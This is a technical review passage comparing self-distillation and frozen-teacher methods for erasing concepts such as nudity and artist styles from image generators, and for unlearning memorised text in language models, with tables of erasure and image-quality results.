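Kim and colleagues call the EMA copy the teacher, but both their equation and their pseudo-code take the target from the student. If the teacher is the model that supplies the target, then in SDD the student being trained is its own teacher, and the EMA copy only supplies the images on which the two predictions are compared. Kim and colleagues use the EMA copy for this because it loses the concept more slowly than the student, so its images keep showing what remains to be removed.

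As the one-number example showed, a target of zero gap settles under every teacher schedule, so SDD doesn't need a moving average to close the gap between the two predictions. The risk to stability is that both predictions drift together, because an empty prompt passes through the same cross-attention layers as "nudity" and the loss has no term that anchors the unprompted prediction.

### Nude images before and after

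Kim and colleagues generated 5,000 images from prompts of the form "Japan body", with 50 country names, and counted those that the classifier NudeNet scored above 0.7 for nudity. They then generated images from 30,000 ordinary captions to check whether erasing nudity had made other images worse. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from real photographs, and LPIPS measures how much each image differs from the one the original model makes from the same noise. Lower is better for both. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its caption, and higher is better.

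| Model | Flagged as nude | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, version 1.4 | 74.18% | 21.348 | – | 0.2771 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 4.30% | 13.634 | 0.1574 | 0.2709 |
| ESD-u, η = 3 | 43.30% | – | – | – |
| ESD-x, η = 3 | 14.32% | 13.808 | 0.1587 | 0.2690 |
| SDD | 1.68% | 15.423 | 0.1797 | 0.2673 |

SDD leaves about 84 flagged images out of 5,000, against 716 for ESD-x, but does slightly worse on all three quality measures. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each image during generation and changes no weights, comes fairly close to SDD on nudity with better quality scores. The comparison somewhat favors Safe Latent Diffusion, because Kim and colleagues gave it "nudity, sexual" as the concept to avoid and gave SDD only "nudity". Users can also remove its protection by switching it off.

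The FID column is hard to interpret because the original model scores worst. Gandikota and colleagues also saw FID improve after erasure, from 14.50 to 13.68. They suggest that a model that has lost nudity may resemble the reference photographs more, since those contain none. If so, a better FID partly reflects the erasure itself. LPIPS is more useful here because it compares each image with the original model's. By that measure, SDD changed ordinary images more than ESD-x did.

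SDD's lead was larger in absolute terms when Kim and colleagues removed 20 concepts at once, including violence, drug use and nudity. ESD-x left 47.38% of the "body" images flagged, compared with 12.62% for SDD. On a separate set of prompts known to produce inappropriate images, the share of images flagged by a second classifier fell from 24.42% to 13.04% with ESD-x and to 5.03% with SDD. SDD's CLIP score dropped to 0.2560, the lowest of any method in the comparison.

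Kim and colleagues argue that negative guidance works poorly with many concepts because the directions it subtracts may cancel each other out. They also changed SDD for this test so that the EMA copy generates each image from one randomly chosen concept, and the student's prompt then lists all 20. Generating images from all 20 at once worked less well in their preliminary trials, so part of SDD's advantage may come from how they chose its training images.

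### When the student outlives its usefulness

The student removes the concept early in training. When training continued past that point, Kim and colleagues saw the student produce geometric patterns or plain single-colour backgrounds unrelated to the prompt, which they call overfitting. The EMA copy did this much less.

The example images show a milder form of the same damage. In a run that erased the style of the painter Thomas Kinkade, the prompt was for a cottage in the countryside. The student lost the style within 300 steps, but its pictures then moved further and further from the original scene. The EMA copy took around 1,000 steps to lose most of the style and still drew the countryside. After a run that erased Van Gogh, the student responded to the prompt "Sunflowers by Vincent van Gogh" with photographs of sunflowers, losing the painted medium as well as his style. The EMA copy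 produced paintings in another style.

A live target could produce this pattern, because the loss stays close to zero once the two predictions agree, however far both have drifted. The optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a tiny loss does not guarantee tiny steps, and random fluctuations can keep moving the weights. Kim and colleagues found that a learning rate that rises over the first 500 steps and then decays made the model less vulnerable than a constant rate did. That fits this explanation, though they didn't measure how far the unprompted prediction had moved. They advise generating images from intermediate checkpoints and looking for signs of degeneration.

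### How much of the starting model remains

The EMA copy also has a simpler advantage over the student, which is that it has moved less. Each step multiplies the starting weights' share of the average by 0.999. After 1,500 steps the share is

0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ = e^(1500 × ln 0.999) ≈ e^(−1.50) ≈ 0.22

so the original, unedited weights still make up about 22% of the released model. About 39% comes from the student's last 500 steps, and the rest from its first 1,000. At step 300, when the student had already lost Kinkade's style, the starting weights' share of the EMA copy was 74%. At step 1,000, when the copy had caught up, it was 37%.

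Even these figures understate the lag, because most of the student snapshots in the average come from before the student finished moving. If the student's weights moved in a straight line at constant speed, the EMA copy would have covered only 48% of the distance after 1,500 steps, which is where the student was at about step 720. This is a rough estimate, since real training paths bend and jitter and averaging cancels some of the jitter, but it does show that the released model is a much weaker edit than the final student.

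The EMA copy's better images therefore have at least two possible explanations. Averaging may remove harmful noise from the student's path, or the copy may not have moved far enough from the starting weights to be damaged. Comparing the copy with a student stopped at an earlier step, or with a plain blend of the starting and final weights, would show which one matters, provided each removed as much nudity as the copy does. Kim and colleagues compare the EMA copy only with students at the same step, where the student is always further along.

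The EMA copy's lag behind the student also explains part of a training curve that the SDD paper presents as an advantage. ESD removed most nudity within 500 steps and then hardly changed, even when training continued to step 2,000. SDD's EMA copy kept improving until, by step 2,000, NudeNet flagged almost nothing. But the SDD student had also removed the concept within 500 steps, so the EMA copy's steady improvement is at least partly the average catching up with the student.

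### What the comparison with ESD isolates

ESD-x and SDD train the same layers, which makes them the closest pair in the table. Nearly everything else differs.

| | ESD-x, η = 3 | SDD |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the target | Frozen copy | Current student |
| Target | Unprompted prediction minus 3 times the gap | Unprompted prediction |
| Source of the images | Current student | EMA copy |
| Training steps | 1,000 | 1,500 |
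| Released model | Student | EMA copy |

The drop from 14.32% to 1.68% could come from any of these rows or from several together. Kim and colleagues attribute it mainly to the target, noting that negative prompting, which pushes away from nudity during generation without any training, also left 20.44% of images flagged. That result is reasonable evidence against using negative guidance to remove nudity, but little evidence about moving targets, since a frozen copy can supply an unprompted prediction just as easily.

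That missing version, with the same loss but a frozen source for the target, is the most important experiment for judging stability. If its student also decayed into patterns, the moving target could not be the cause. Taking a moving average of ESD's weights would show whether averaging protects image quality when the target is frozen. Without these runs, SDD shows that a live target can remove a concept in 1,500 steps and leave a usable averaged model, but not that the self-supplied target made the method better than ESD.

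In *D-OPSD*, a 2026 study of ability training in image models, training collapsed with a live teacher and was stable with a frozen one, but an EMA teacher with a decay of 0.9999 did best. This suggests that the choice of teacher can decide the outcome, although the experiment was on a different task.

### Replacing the word "nudity" with human judgments

The same six authors returned to SDD a year later in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024). They argue that a single word is a poor description of what people object to. Their method, Human Feedback Inversion (HFI), replaces the word in the prompt with a learned token, which is a vector.

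To learn the token for nudity, they generated 1,000 images with the original model and asked five people to label some of them, collecting 650 responses on 450 images within three hours. They trained a small reward model to predict these labels and used it to score all the images. They then searched for the token vector that best leads the model to reproduce the 50 highest-scoring images. SDD runs as before with this token in place of "nudity", except that training concentrates on the middle of the denoising process, where the prompt has the most effect.

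People choose what SDD erases through the prompt, but the target is still the student's own unprompted prediction. The 2024 paper says the EMA teacher helps provide suitable targets, but its equation also takes the target from the student.

The 2024 tests reused the "body" prompts and NudeNet threshold from 2023 and added a detector for exposed body parts. The classifier flags 74.18% of the original model's images, but the detector finds exposed body parts in only 32.14%.

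| Method | Flagged, using the word | Flagged, using HFI | Exposed parts, using the word | Exposed parts, using HFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x, η = 3 | 14.32% | 4.18% | 2.98% | 3.30% |
| ESD-u, η = 3 | 4.44% | 0.80% | 0.48% | 0.46% |
| SDD | 2.78% | 0.28% | 0.60% | 0.32% |

The classifier still detected some nudity after SDD, and HFI cut that amount by nine tenths. HFI also improved both versions of ESD, so its benefit does not depend on a training target that changes during fine-tuning.

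ESD-u's 4.44% is more surprising, since the same setting left 43.30% of images flagged in the 2023 table. The newer figure removes most of SDD's lead over ESD, and when both methods use the plain word, ESD-u leaves slightly fewer images with exposed body parts. The 2023 comparison used ESD-x, the variant that Gandikota and colleagues did not recommend for nudity. SDD still changes ordinary images less than ESD-u does, with an LPIPS of 0.1667 against 0.2249.

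The FID ranking also changed. On 10,000 captions, the original model scored 16.636, SDD 17.362 and ESD-x 18.517, so SDD now scored better than ESD-x, and both were worse than the original. The 2023 gap between 13.808 and 15.423 is therefore weak evidence that SDD does more damage.

HFI's results on artists help separate damage caused by the loop from damage caused by the prompt. Kim and colleagues asked each model for paintings in Van Gogh's style and used a classifier to count how many outputs still looked like his work and how many were photographs. With his name as the target, SDD cut the share that looked like his work from 95.9% to 20.6% but raised the share of photographs from 2.9% to 25.5%. With the learned token, 9.5% still looked like Van Gogh and only 5.1% were photographs. Both runs used the same loss and moving average, so much of the damage came from targeting a name that also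 carries the general idea of a painting. The token helped less with Edward Hopper, where the share of photographs was 41.1% with his name and 27.9% with the token.

The paper's ablation changes only the images used to learn the token. When Kim and colleagues picked generated images at random instead of by human feedback, the share of images flagged for nudity rose by 1.74 percentage points, from 0.28% to about 2.0%. Every version tested keeps the EMA copy, so the 2024 paper still doesn't show how much that copy contributes.

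### A later test by another group

In *All but One*, Hong, Lee and Woo (2023) compared ESD and SDD with their own method, tracking the images each produced during training. They found that SDD progressed more steadily at first than ESD, which erased quickly but erratically. From step 1,000, however, SDD's images for several sexual prompts collapsed into military scenes. The paper shows SDD's images only up to step 1,400 because the model "completely breaks" at step 2,000.

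Kim and colleagues had reported that NudeNet flagged almost nothing at step 2,000. Both observations can be true, because a nudity classifier can pass a broken image. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with SDD, found that classifiers such as NudeNet often score the meaningless noise of a collapsed model as safe. Its evaluation uses a vision-language model to sort images into safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and irrelevant to the prompt. SDD's 1.68% also comes from NudeNet, so it can't show how many of the images that passed were intact.

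If Hong and colleagues generated their images with the student, they confirmed a failure that Kim and colleagues had already described. If they used the EMA copy, the failure occurred in the released model even though the initial weights still made up 13.5% of its average.

Hong and colleagues suspect that the unprompted prediction is the weak point because the same weights produce both it and the prompted prediction. Their method therefore trains only the difference between the two and adds a penalty that keeps the student's unprompted prediction close to a frozen copy's. To measure side effects, they generated images of 1,000 random objects from the same noise before and after the edit and compared them by structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

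| Model | NudeNet score | Similarity to original images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, version 1.4 | 0.69 | – | 13.59 |
| ESD | 0.04 | 0.231 | 14.27 |
| SDD | 0.05 | 0.309 | 14.11 |
| Hong and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.762 | 13.19 |

The anchored model keeps ordinary images much closer to the original but removes far less nudity. It also trains for only 200 steps and changes different layers, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the anchor. In a cleaner test that varied only the weight of the penalty, a heavier penalty kept images closer to the original. This supports the idea that drift in the unprompted prediction causes part of the damage, but preventing the drift also weakened the erasure.

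## Erasing image concepts with a frozen reference on the model's own samples

Hong and colleagues used a frozen copy only to keep ordinary predictions from changing, but a frozen copy can also supply the erasure target. By late 2026, image researchers were combining such targets with images that the student generates during training, although one of the first erasure methods used neither.

### Concept Ablation's live target

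Concept Ablation replaces an unwanted concept with a broader one, so that a prompt for Grumpy Cat produces an ordinary cat. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) derives the method with a frozen target. In the derivation, the original model predicts the noise for "a cute little cat", and the student learns to predict the same noise for "a cute little Grumpy Cat".

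Kumari and colleagues train with a different loss because sampling from the original model would take too long and keeping two large networks loaded would take too much memory. They take the "cat" prediction from the student's current weights, behind a stop-gradient. They acknowledge that this assumes the model stays similar on the replacement concept during fine-tuning. The teacher therefore changes as the student trains, but the images stay fixed because the original model generates 1,000 of them in advance.

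This assumption can fail because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", so training on the first can also change the second. Kumari and colleagues therefore add the ordinary training loss on the stored cat images with their original prompts. The original model generated those images, so this term ties the live target to the starting point. SDD's loss has no term that does this.

They also tried a fixed target. The student receives a stored cat picture with noise added and a "Grumpy Cat" prompt, and has to predict that noise. The live target converged faster and preserved related concepts as well or better. This favours the live target in short runs (about five minutes each), but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a live target, because the fixed target is also more random. A model's prediction averages out much of the randomness in the added noise. The main experiments don't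 use the frozen network from the derivation.

*Unmasking the Veil* (2024) re-examined the method and found that it works less well when the concept is far from its replacement. Kumari and colleagues had already found that after they removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his *Starry Night*. A version trained on images of the unwanted concept rather than its replacement removed famous paintings too, but did slightly worse on objects such as Grumpy Cat. The results therefore depend on the choice of training images as well as the target.

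### The loss in OPSD-Erase

*OPSD-Erase*, from November 2026, combines a frozen reference with the student's own images, as the first section outlined. To turn cats into dogs, the erase prompt c₁ might be "a small cat on a chair", the safe prompt c₂ "a small dog on a chair", and the anchor prompt c₃ "a teapot on a table". The student generates each image in ten denoising steps, and the trainer stores every half-finished version along the way. The loss over these stored images is

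Σⱼ ½‖μ_θ(xⱼ, c₁) − μ_ref(xⱼ, c₂)‖² + λ Σⱼ ½‖μ_θ(xⱼ, c₃) − μ_ref(xⱼ, c₃)‖²

where xⱼ is a half-finished image, μ_θ(xⱼ, c) is the slightly cleaner image the student would produce from it with prompt c, and μ_ref is the frozen copy's version. The two sums use different images, since the student generates the first set from c₁ and the second from c₃. In practice the trainer sets no explicit λ and simply mixes erase and anchor prompts one to one. The samplers here add no noise, so the loss leaves out the variance by which a KL divergence would divide each distance.

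The optimiser treats the stored images as fixed and changes only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the attention layers. The idea of having a teacher score the student's own samples comes partly from language-model training, which a later section covers.

Freezing the copy rules out feedback through its weights, but the student still determines which half-finished images the copy has to continue. Early in training, these images contain the beginnings of a cat, which the copy must turn into a dog. As the student learns, the images look more like dogs from the start, so the target should improve even though the copy doesn't change.

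### Erasure and quality on two generators

*OPSD-Erase* tests the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Z-Image, a newer flow model. The table gives the share of images that NudeNet flagged. The I2P prompts come from real users, and attackers optimised the other four sets to get past defences.

| Prompt set | Stable Diffusion before | After | Z-Image before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 34.69% | 0.54% | 10.63% | 1.07% |
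| MMA | 79.00% | 0.60% | 42.30% | 0.00% |
| P4D | 83.44% | 1.99% | 46.36% | 0.00% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 59.49% | 0.00% | 41.77% | 1.27% |
| UnlearnDiff | 57.75% | 0.00% | 17.61% | 2.81% |

Ordinary images changed little. On Stable Diffusion, FID went from 27.18 to 27.23 and the CLIP score from 30.97 to 30.79. On Z-Image, the GenEval score, which measures whether a picture contains the objects named in its prompt, fell from 61.21 to 59.05.

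The lead over the best earlier fine-tuning method, TRCE, is small. TRCE left 1.27% of the Ring-A-Bell images and 0.70% of the UnlearnDiff images flagged. The percentages in the table fit sets of 79 and 142 prompts, so each difference is a single image. ESD barely works in this comparison, leaving 31.15% of I2P images flagged, so the lead over it is much larger. The baseline is probably a weaker variant or setting of ESD, because Gandikota and colleagues had removed 83% of exposed body parts with their recommended version.

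The comparison with ESD is more useful on Z-Image. *OPSD-Erase* adapts ESD to this model and uses both ESD and its own method to remove seven categories of harmful content at once, and separately to remove ten everyday objects.

| Z-Image model | Harmful images | GenEval | Objects still drawn | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.2% | 61.21 | 76–100% | 61.21 |
| Adapted ESD | 1.3% | 14.48 | 3–50% | 15.24 |
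| *OPSD-Erase* | 4.1% | 55.23 | 0% | 60.07 |

The adapted ESD has the lowest rate of harmful images because it has lost most of its ability to follow prompts. ESD also takes its target from a frozen copy of the model, so freezing that copy did not prevent the collapse. Two differences could each explain the damage. ESD steers away from a concept without specifying what to draw instead, and its published form has no anchor prompts.

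### Which part of OPSD-Erase does the work

*OPSD-Erase* does not test a moving teacher, training without anchor prompts, or the same loss on stored images. Its main evidence for using the student's own samples is a measurement on finished models. At each denoising step, the measurement compares the edited model's next step under the erase prompt with the frozen copy's next step under the safe prompt. The difference stayed small for *OPSD-Erase* but grew for Concept Ablation as the images moved away from those the original model would have produced.

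A small difference is expected from a model trained to minimise it. The growth for Concept Ablation is more informative, and *OPSD-Erase* attributes it to the fixed set of training images. But if the comparison used Concept Ablation as published, its target also came from the live student, and drift in that target could contribute to a mismatch with the frozen copy. When the task was to turn cats into dogs, both methods left cats in 1% of images from reworded prompts. Concept Ablation raised FID from 27.18 to 30.44, and *OPSD-Erase* raised it to 27.77.

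Another test removed ten objects one after another, each time starting from the previously edited model. All ten stayed at 0%, and the final GenEval score was 61.58. This is good evidence that repeated edits need not accumulate damage. The paper doesn't state whether the frozen reference stayed the original model or became the latest edited one, which limits what the test shows about teachers. Updating the reference after each edit would be a periodic refresh, with ten chances for errors to enter the target.

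### Expert teachers and a retention teacher

*FlowErase-OPD*, from August 2026, tests training without an anchor. It removes twelve concepts from FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast flow model. The concepts are nudity, Van Gogh's style and ten objects such as parachutes and churches. The method first uses reinforcement learning to make twelve expert teachers, each with one concept removed. The student then generates images from prompts for a concept and learns to match that concept's expert at every step. Student and expert receive the same prompt, so they differ only in their weights. The experts stay fixed while the student learns, but they were trained with a reward, so they are closer to an outside reference than to a frozen copy of the starting model.

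A thirteenth teacher, the retention teacher, is the original model. It receives captions of ordinary photographs, with the names of the erased concepts removed. All the student's changes are in an adapter, so the trainer gets this teacher by switching the adapter off and does not need a second full network. Avoiding a second network was one of Kumari and colleagues' reasons for using a live target.

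The retention teacher's share of the training batches rises from near zero to 25% over the first ten epochs, so that erasure can start. After each epoch, the trainer computes a loss that measures how far the student is from each expert. If the largest loss is 0.001 or less, the retention share goes up by three percentage points, and if it is 0.004 or more, the share goes down by three points. These adjustments keep the share between 15% and 30%.

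Each expert gets a share of the remaining batches proportional to its loss raised to a chosen power. Suppose the power is 1, the retention share is 25%, and three concepts have losses of 0.004, 0.001 and 0.001. The first concept gets half of all batches and the other two get 12.5% each. A concept with a higher loss also gets a larger weight in the total loss. *FlowErase-OPD* says this removes the need to tune each concept by hand, but its settings still give nudity four times the initial sampling weight and three times the initial loss weight of the other concepts.

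| Training | Nudity left | Objects left | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 43.55 | 31.22 |
| Experts only | 11.29% | 4.60% | 45.33 | 30.68 |
| With retention teacher, no adaptive control | 32.56% | 5.27% | 41.36 | 32.02 |
| With retention teacher, adaptive control | 10.96% | 0.62% | 42.05 | 31.25 |

Without the retention teacher, image quality fell slightly but did not collapse. Adding the teacher without adaptive control improved quality but nearly tripled the remaining nudity. Photograph captions often describe people, so the retention teacher pulled the student back towards the original model on images that overlap with nudity. Hong and colleagues found the same trade-off with their penalty.

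Adaptive control appears to remove the trade-off, but the last row seems to combine results from two checkpoints. In a separate test of training length, 1,000 epochs left 10.96% of nudity and 5.24% of objects, while 4,000 epochs left 12.79% and 0.62%. The last row's FID and CLIP score match the 4,000-epoch model. At that checkpoint, adaptive control left slightly more nudity than the experts alone but far fewer objects, and image quality was better. The test is also evidence of stability, since FID rose only from 41.29 to 42.05 when training ran four times as long.

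*FlowErase-OPD* also shows how much a student depends on its teachers. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it used ESD to make the experts. The nudity expert's erasure was incomplete, with 357 exposed body parts against 621 for the original model, and the student nearly matched it with 356.

### Fast generators and a faulty erasure direction

*OPSD-Erase* takes its training target from a safe prompt, and *FlowErase-OPD* uses experts. ESD and many later methods compute their targets from δ, the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. *Haste Makes Waste?* (October 2026) argues that δ is a poor guide in generators that need only one to four denoising steps.

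Developers usually make such a generator by training it to reproduce the output of a slower model, including the exaggeration that classifier-free guidance adds. In the first section's example, guidance raised one coordinate of the prompted prediction from 0.5 to 1.1. A fast model that has learned the guided output predicts 1.1 directly. If its unprompted prediction is still 0.2, the gap has grown from 0.3 to 0.9, and ESD's target at η = 1 becomes −0.7 instead of −0.1. This training often doesn't target the unprompted prediction, which then shifts only because it shares weights with the prompted one, and that shift distorts δ further.

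To measure this, *Haste Makes Waste?* computed δ for "nudity" on 1,000 noisy versions of real images. It then used cosine similarity to compare the direction of δ in each fast model with its direction in a slower model from the same family. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Fast model | Slower model | Cosine similarity | Size of δ relative to the slower model |
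|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | SD3.5 Large | 0.30 | 1.2–3.9 times |
| FLUX Schnell | FLUX Dev | 0.07 | 2–5 times |
| FLUX SCFM | FLUX Dev | 0.64 | about 1.4 times |

The FLUX Schnell result needs some caution because Schnell's developer hasn't disclosed which model it learned from, and that model may not be FLUX Dev. FLUX SCFM, which the researchers made themselves with a lighter method, shows the same effect more weakly.

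Freezing a copy of the fast model keeps the training target stable but doesn't correct its direction, which is already wrong before erasure begins. ESD cut the share of images flagged for nudity from 25.6% to 5.7% on FLUX Dev, but only from 23.5% to 17.9% on the faster FLUX Schnell.

*Haste Makes Waste?* describes its analysis as diagnostic and doesn't claim a full causal account. Raising the guidance setting on FLUX Dev from 1 to 3.5 made δ about 3.6 times as large, but its cosine similarity with FLUX Schnell's δ rose only from 0.055 to 0.068. Guidance therefore accounts for the size of δ better than for its direction. Setting guidance to 1 during erasure makes δ smaller, but with another erasure method, EraseAnything, it left more nudity, 13.8% instead of 8.2% on FLUX Dev and 26.3% instead of 16.3% on FLUX SCFM. Another possible cause is fragility, since small changes to the weights altered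 FLUX Schnell's predictions about four times as much as FLUX Dev's.

Its own method, DICE, keeps ESD's target but applies it to different images. A frozen copy generates a finished image of the concept, and the trainer mixes that image with random noise in a proportion drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. DICE also penalises attention to the concept's words and keeps the student's predictions close to the frozen copy's. The table gives the share of images flagged for nudity, with a human-preference score (HPSv2, higher is better) in brackets.

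| Model | No erasure | ESD | DICE | DICE on the model's own denoising path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | 32.3% (0.287) | 15.0% (0.285) | 3.2% (0.283) | 2.7% (0.265) |
| FLUX Schnell | 23.5% (0.291) | 17.9% (0.280) | 4.6% (0.289) | 8.0% (0.279) |
| FLUX SCFM | 32.8% (0.278) | 8.4% (0.278) | 5.3% (0.277) | 1.3% (0.265) |

The last column seems to contradict *OPSD-Erase*, because training on the model's own half-finished images lowered quality on all three models. The two papers also disagree about earlier practice. *OPSD-Erase* says that existing methods train on images the edited model wouldn't produce, while *Haste Makes Waste?* says that fine-tuning methods typically train on the model's own images, which is true of ESD.

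The results are compatible if training on a model's own samples helps only where the target is sound. A generator with one to four steps spends most of them near pure noise, where the error in δ is largest, so training on its own samples concentrates on the worst targets. *FlowErase-OPD* also trained FLUX Schnell on its own samples, using twelve denoising steps and experts in place of δ, and the trained model's image quality stayed close to the original's.

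In DICE's ablations, a frozen copy also worked better than the standard training loss for preserving ordinary behaviour. Kumari and colleagues used the standard loss for this, but a fast model no longer minimises it, so training on it moves the weights away from their trained values from the first step. Replacing the frozen copy with the standard loss raised SD3.5 Turbo's flagged share from 3.2% to 12.5% and lowered its preference score from 0.283 to 0.277.

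### Image models that predict tokens

Some image generators work like language models and build a picture one token at a time, in a fixed order. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, adapt ESD's frozen target to three of them. The frozen teacher first generates an image from the unwanted prompt, which takes 1,024 tokens in a model called Liquid. It then processes those tokens twice, with and without the prompt, and gives every possible next token a raw score each time. The target score is

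score without prompt − η × (score with prompt − score without prompt)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, a red patch and a grey one. Without the prompt, both score 1, so each has a probability of 50%. With the prompt "Coca-Cola logo", red scores 3 and grey still scores 1, so red's probability rises to 88%. At η = 2, the target score for red is 1 − 2 × (3 − 1) = −3 and grey's stays at 1, so red's target probability is about 2%. The student is trained to match these target distributions at every position in the image, using forward KL.

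The teacher supplies both the images and the targets, so this training is off-policy. Obliviate therefore tests whether a frozen target also works for this kind of model, but not whether training on the student's own samples helps.

The frozen target worked only when the scores with and without the prompt were computed from the same partial image. An earlier method, EAR, generated one image with the prompt and another without it, then subtracted the scores position by position. Halfway through, the two images may show very different things, and the subtraction then mostly reflects that difference. When Shakibania and colleagues tried this on Liquid, image generation broke down well before the Coca-Cola branding disappeared. The teacher's weights never changed, so the damage came from its inputs. Training was stable with a shared image, but learning from one position per update removed nothing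 in the first 40 steps, while learning from all positions removed the branding within 20.

| Model | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell prompts | Gore | Coca-Cola branding | FID, nudity erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 91.58% → 3.15% | 87.65% → 39.06% | 94.60% → 5.22% | 14.24 → 15.41 |
| Emu3-Gen | 82.10% → 11.57% | 86.94% → 56.78% | 98.74% → 4.14% | 12.14 → 15.33 |
| Janus-Pro | 55.79% → 1.05% | 94.74% → 77.83% | 87.77% → 0.18% | 12.39 → 12.31 |

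EAR left 11.58% of the Ring-A-Bell images on Janus-Pro flagged and raised FID to 31.63. As with ESD, a stronger reversal lowers image quality. Doubling η on Emu3-Gen cut the share of images flagged from 11.57% to 5.26% but raised FID from 15.33 to 25.62.

The wording of the teacher's prompt mattered even more. On Emu3-Gen, the prompt "Coca-Cola logo" left the branding in 4.14% of images, while a detailed description of white script on a red background left it in 91.19%. For nudity, the detailed prompt worked better, leaving an average of 4.76% against 27.78% for a simple one.

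Removing several concepts at once worked less well. Shakibania and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of five object classes on Janus-Pro and merged them. No erased objects remained with one or two classes, but with three, four and five, an average of 12.20%, 25.05% and 47.56% remained. *OPSD-Erase* and *FlowErase-OPD* removed ten or more concepts by training a single adapter on all of them, so merging is a more likely cause of the weaker erasure than the frozen target.

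## Unlearning text with a fixed target or one recomputed at each step

Obliviate trains an image model to give unwanted tokens lower scores. In machine unlearning, researchers use the same idea to remove memorised text, such as a person's address or a copyrighted article, from language models. They train with a forget set, the text to remove, and sometimes a retain set of similar text that the model should keep. The ideal result is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining usually takes too much compute, but several benchmarks include a retrained model for comparison.

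### Lowering a probability with no target

Ordinary training lowers −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token of the training text. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, instead raises −log p on the forget set. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains that the optimiser can always raise this quantity further, because it has no upper limit as p approaches zero. The optimiser can do so by lowering the token's logit (its raw score) or by raising the logits of other tokens.

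The push gets stronger as the model unlearns the text. Its size is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token, so it rises from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to almost 1 when p is close to 0.

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the first belongs to a memorised phone number. Suppose also that the optimiser changes each logit directly, with a step size of 1. After ten steps of gradient ascent, the probabilities are about 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The third token's probability rises to 0.05 along the way and then falls below its starting value, although that token was not being unlearned. Gradient ascent raises each of the other logits in proportion to its token's current probability, so the second token gets nearly all of the increase. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when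 the suppressed token is already unlikely.

A real model uses the same weights to produce the unwanted text and everything else it can write. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that gradient ascent can make the weights and gradients of simple feedforward networks grow without bound. In an experiment in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), the loss on retained text exploded within tens of steps, the utility score fell to zero and the model produced noise. In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied gradient ascent to GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model, for five epochs (passes through the forget set), after which the model answered prompts with "the the the the".

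*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), or NPO, weakens the push as p falls below its starting value p₀. In the per-token form that Dong and colleagues give, NPO multiplies the push by

2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At β = 0.1, the setting they use, this factor starts at 1 and is still 0.67 when p has fallen a thousandfold. NPO therefore slows the decline but gives training no endpoint. *BLADE* (2026) trains the model to spread its probabilities more evenly on the forget set, and it does have an endpoint, because its gradient becomes exactly zero once entropy reaches a chosen fraction of the maximum.

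### The targets in UNDIAL and Unilogit

Self-distillation can also provide an endpoint, because the student stops changing when it matches its target. For each position in the forget set, UNDIAL takes the logits from a frozen copy of the original model and subtracts a fixed number, γ, from the logit of the memorised token. The resulting distribution is the target.

Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, take the logits from the student's current weights instead and recompute the target at every step. They set the memorised token's probability to 1/|V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and leave the other logits alone. To do this, they replace the memorised token's logit with

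ln( Σ exp(hᵢ) / (|V| − 1) )

where the sum runs over the logits hᵢ of all the other tokens.

In the three-token example with γ = 3, UNDIAL multiplies the first token's weight by e⁻³, or about 0.05, which reduces it from 0.90 to 0.045. Dividing all three weights by their new total gives (0.31, 0.55, 0.14). Unilogit sets the first token's probability to one third and splits the rest between the other two in their existing four-to-one ratio. The table shows what happens if the student fits each target exactly before the trainer recomputes it.

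| Target | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL, frozen | (0.31, 0.55, 0.14) | unchanged | unchanged |
| UNDIAL's rule, recomputed | (0.31, 0.55, 0.14) | (0.02, 0.78, 0.20) | (0.00, 0.80, 0.20) |
| Unilogit, recomputed | (0.33, 0.53, 0.13) | unchanged | unchanged |

Each time UNDIAL's target is recomputed, the memorised token's odds are divided by about 20, so its probability keeps falling towards zero. This would still be gentler than gradient ascent, because the push to lower the probability weakens as the probability falls. Unilogit's target stays the same when recomputed once the token's probability reaches 1/|V|, because the rule then requires no further change. Whether a recomputed target settles therefore depends on the rule that produces it, as with the image targets earlier.

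A fixed γ can leave the target too high when the model is very confident. If the model gives a memorised token a probability of 99.99%, subtracting 3 from the logit leaves a target of 99.8%, so the model would still recite the text. Unilogit's target doesn't depend on the model's confidence. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, like Qwen3's, it is always about 0.0007%.

### The ratio among the other tokens

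Unilogit's target fixes the probability of one token but not the ratio among the others. In the table, that ratio stays at four to one only because the student fits each target exactly. Real training takes small steps, and each step raises the second token's logit more than the third's, as gradient ascent does.

A frozen target corrects this later in training because its probabilities for the other two tokens stay at 0.53 and 0.13. A live target uses the student's current ratio between them. If the optimiser changes the three logits directly in very small steps, training with Unilogit's live target ends at about (0.33, 0.62, 0.05), and the ratio grows from 4:1 to 13:1. The logits follow the same path as in gradient ascent but stop when the memorised token's probability reaches one third. The result is the same for forward KL and for reverse KL, which Unilogit uses.

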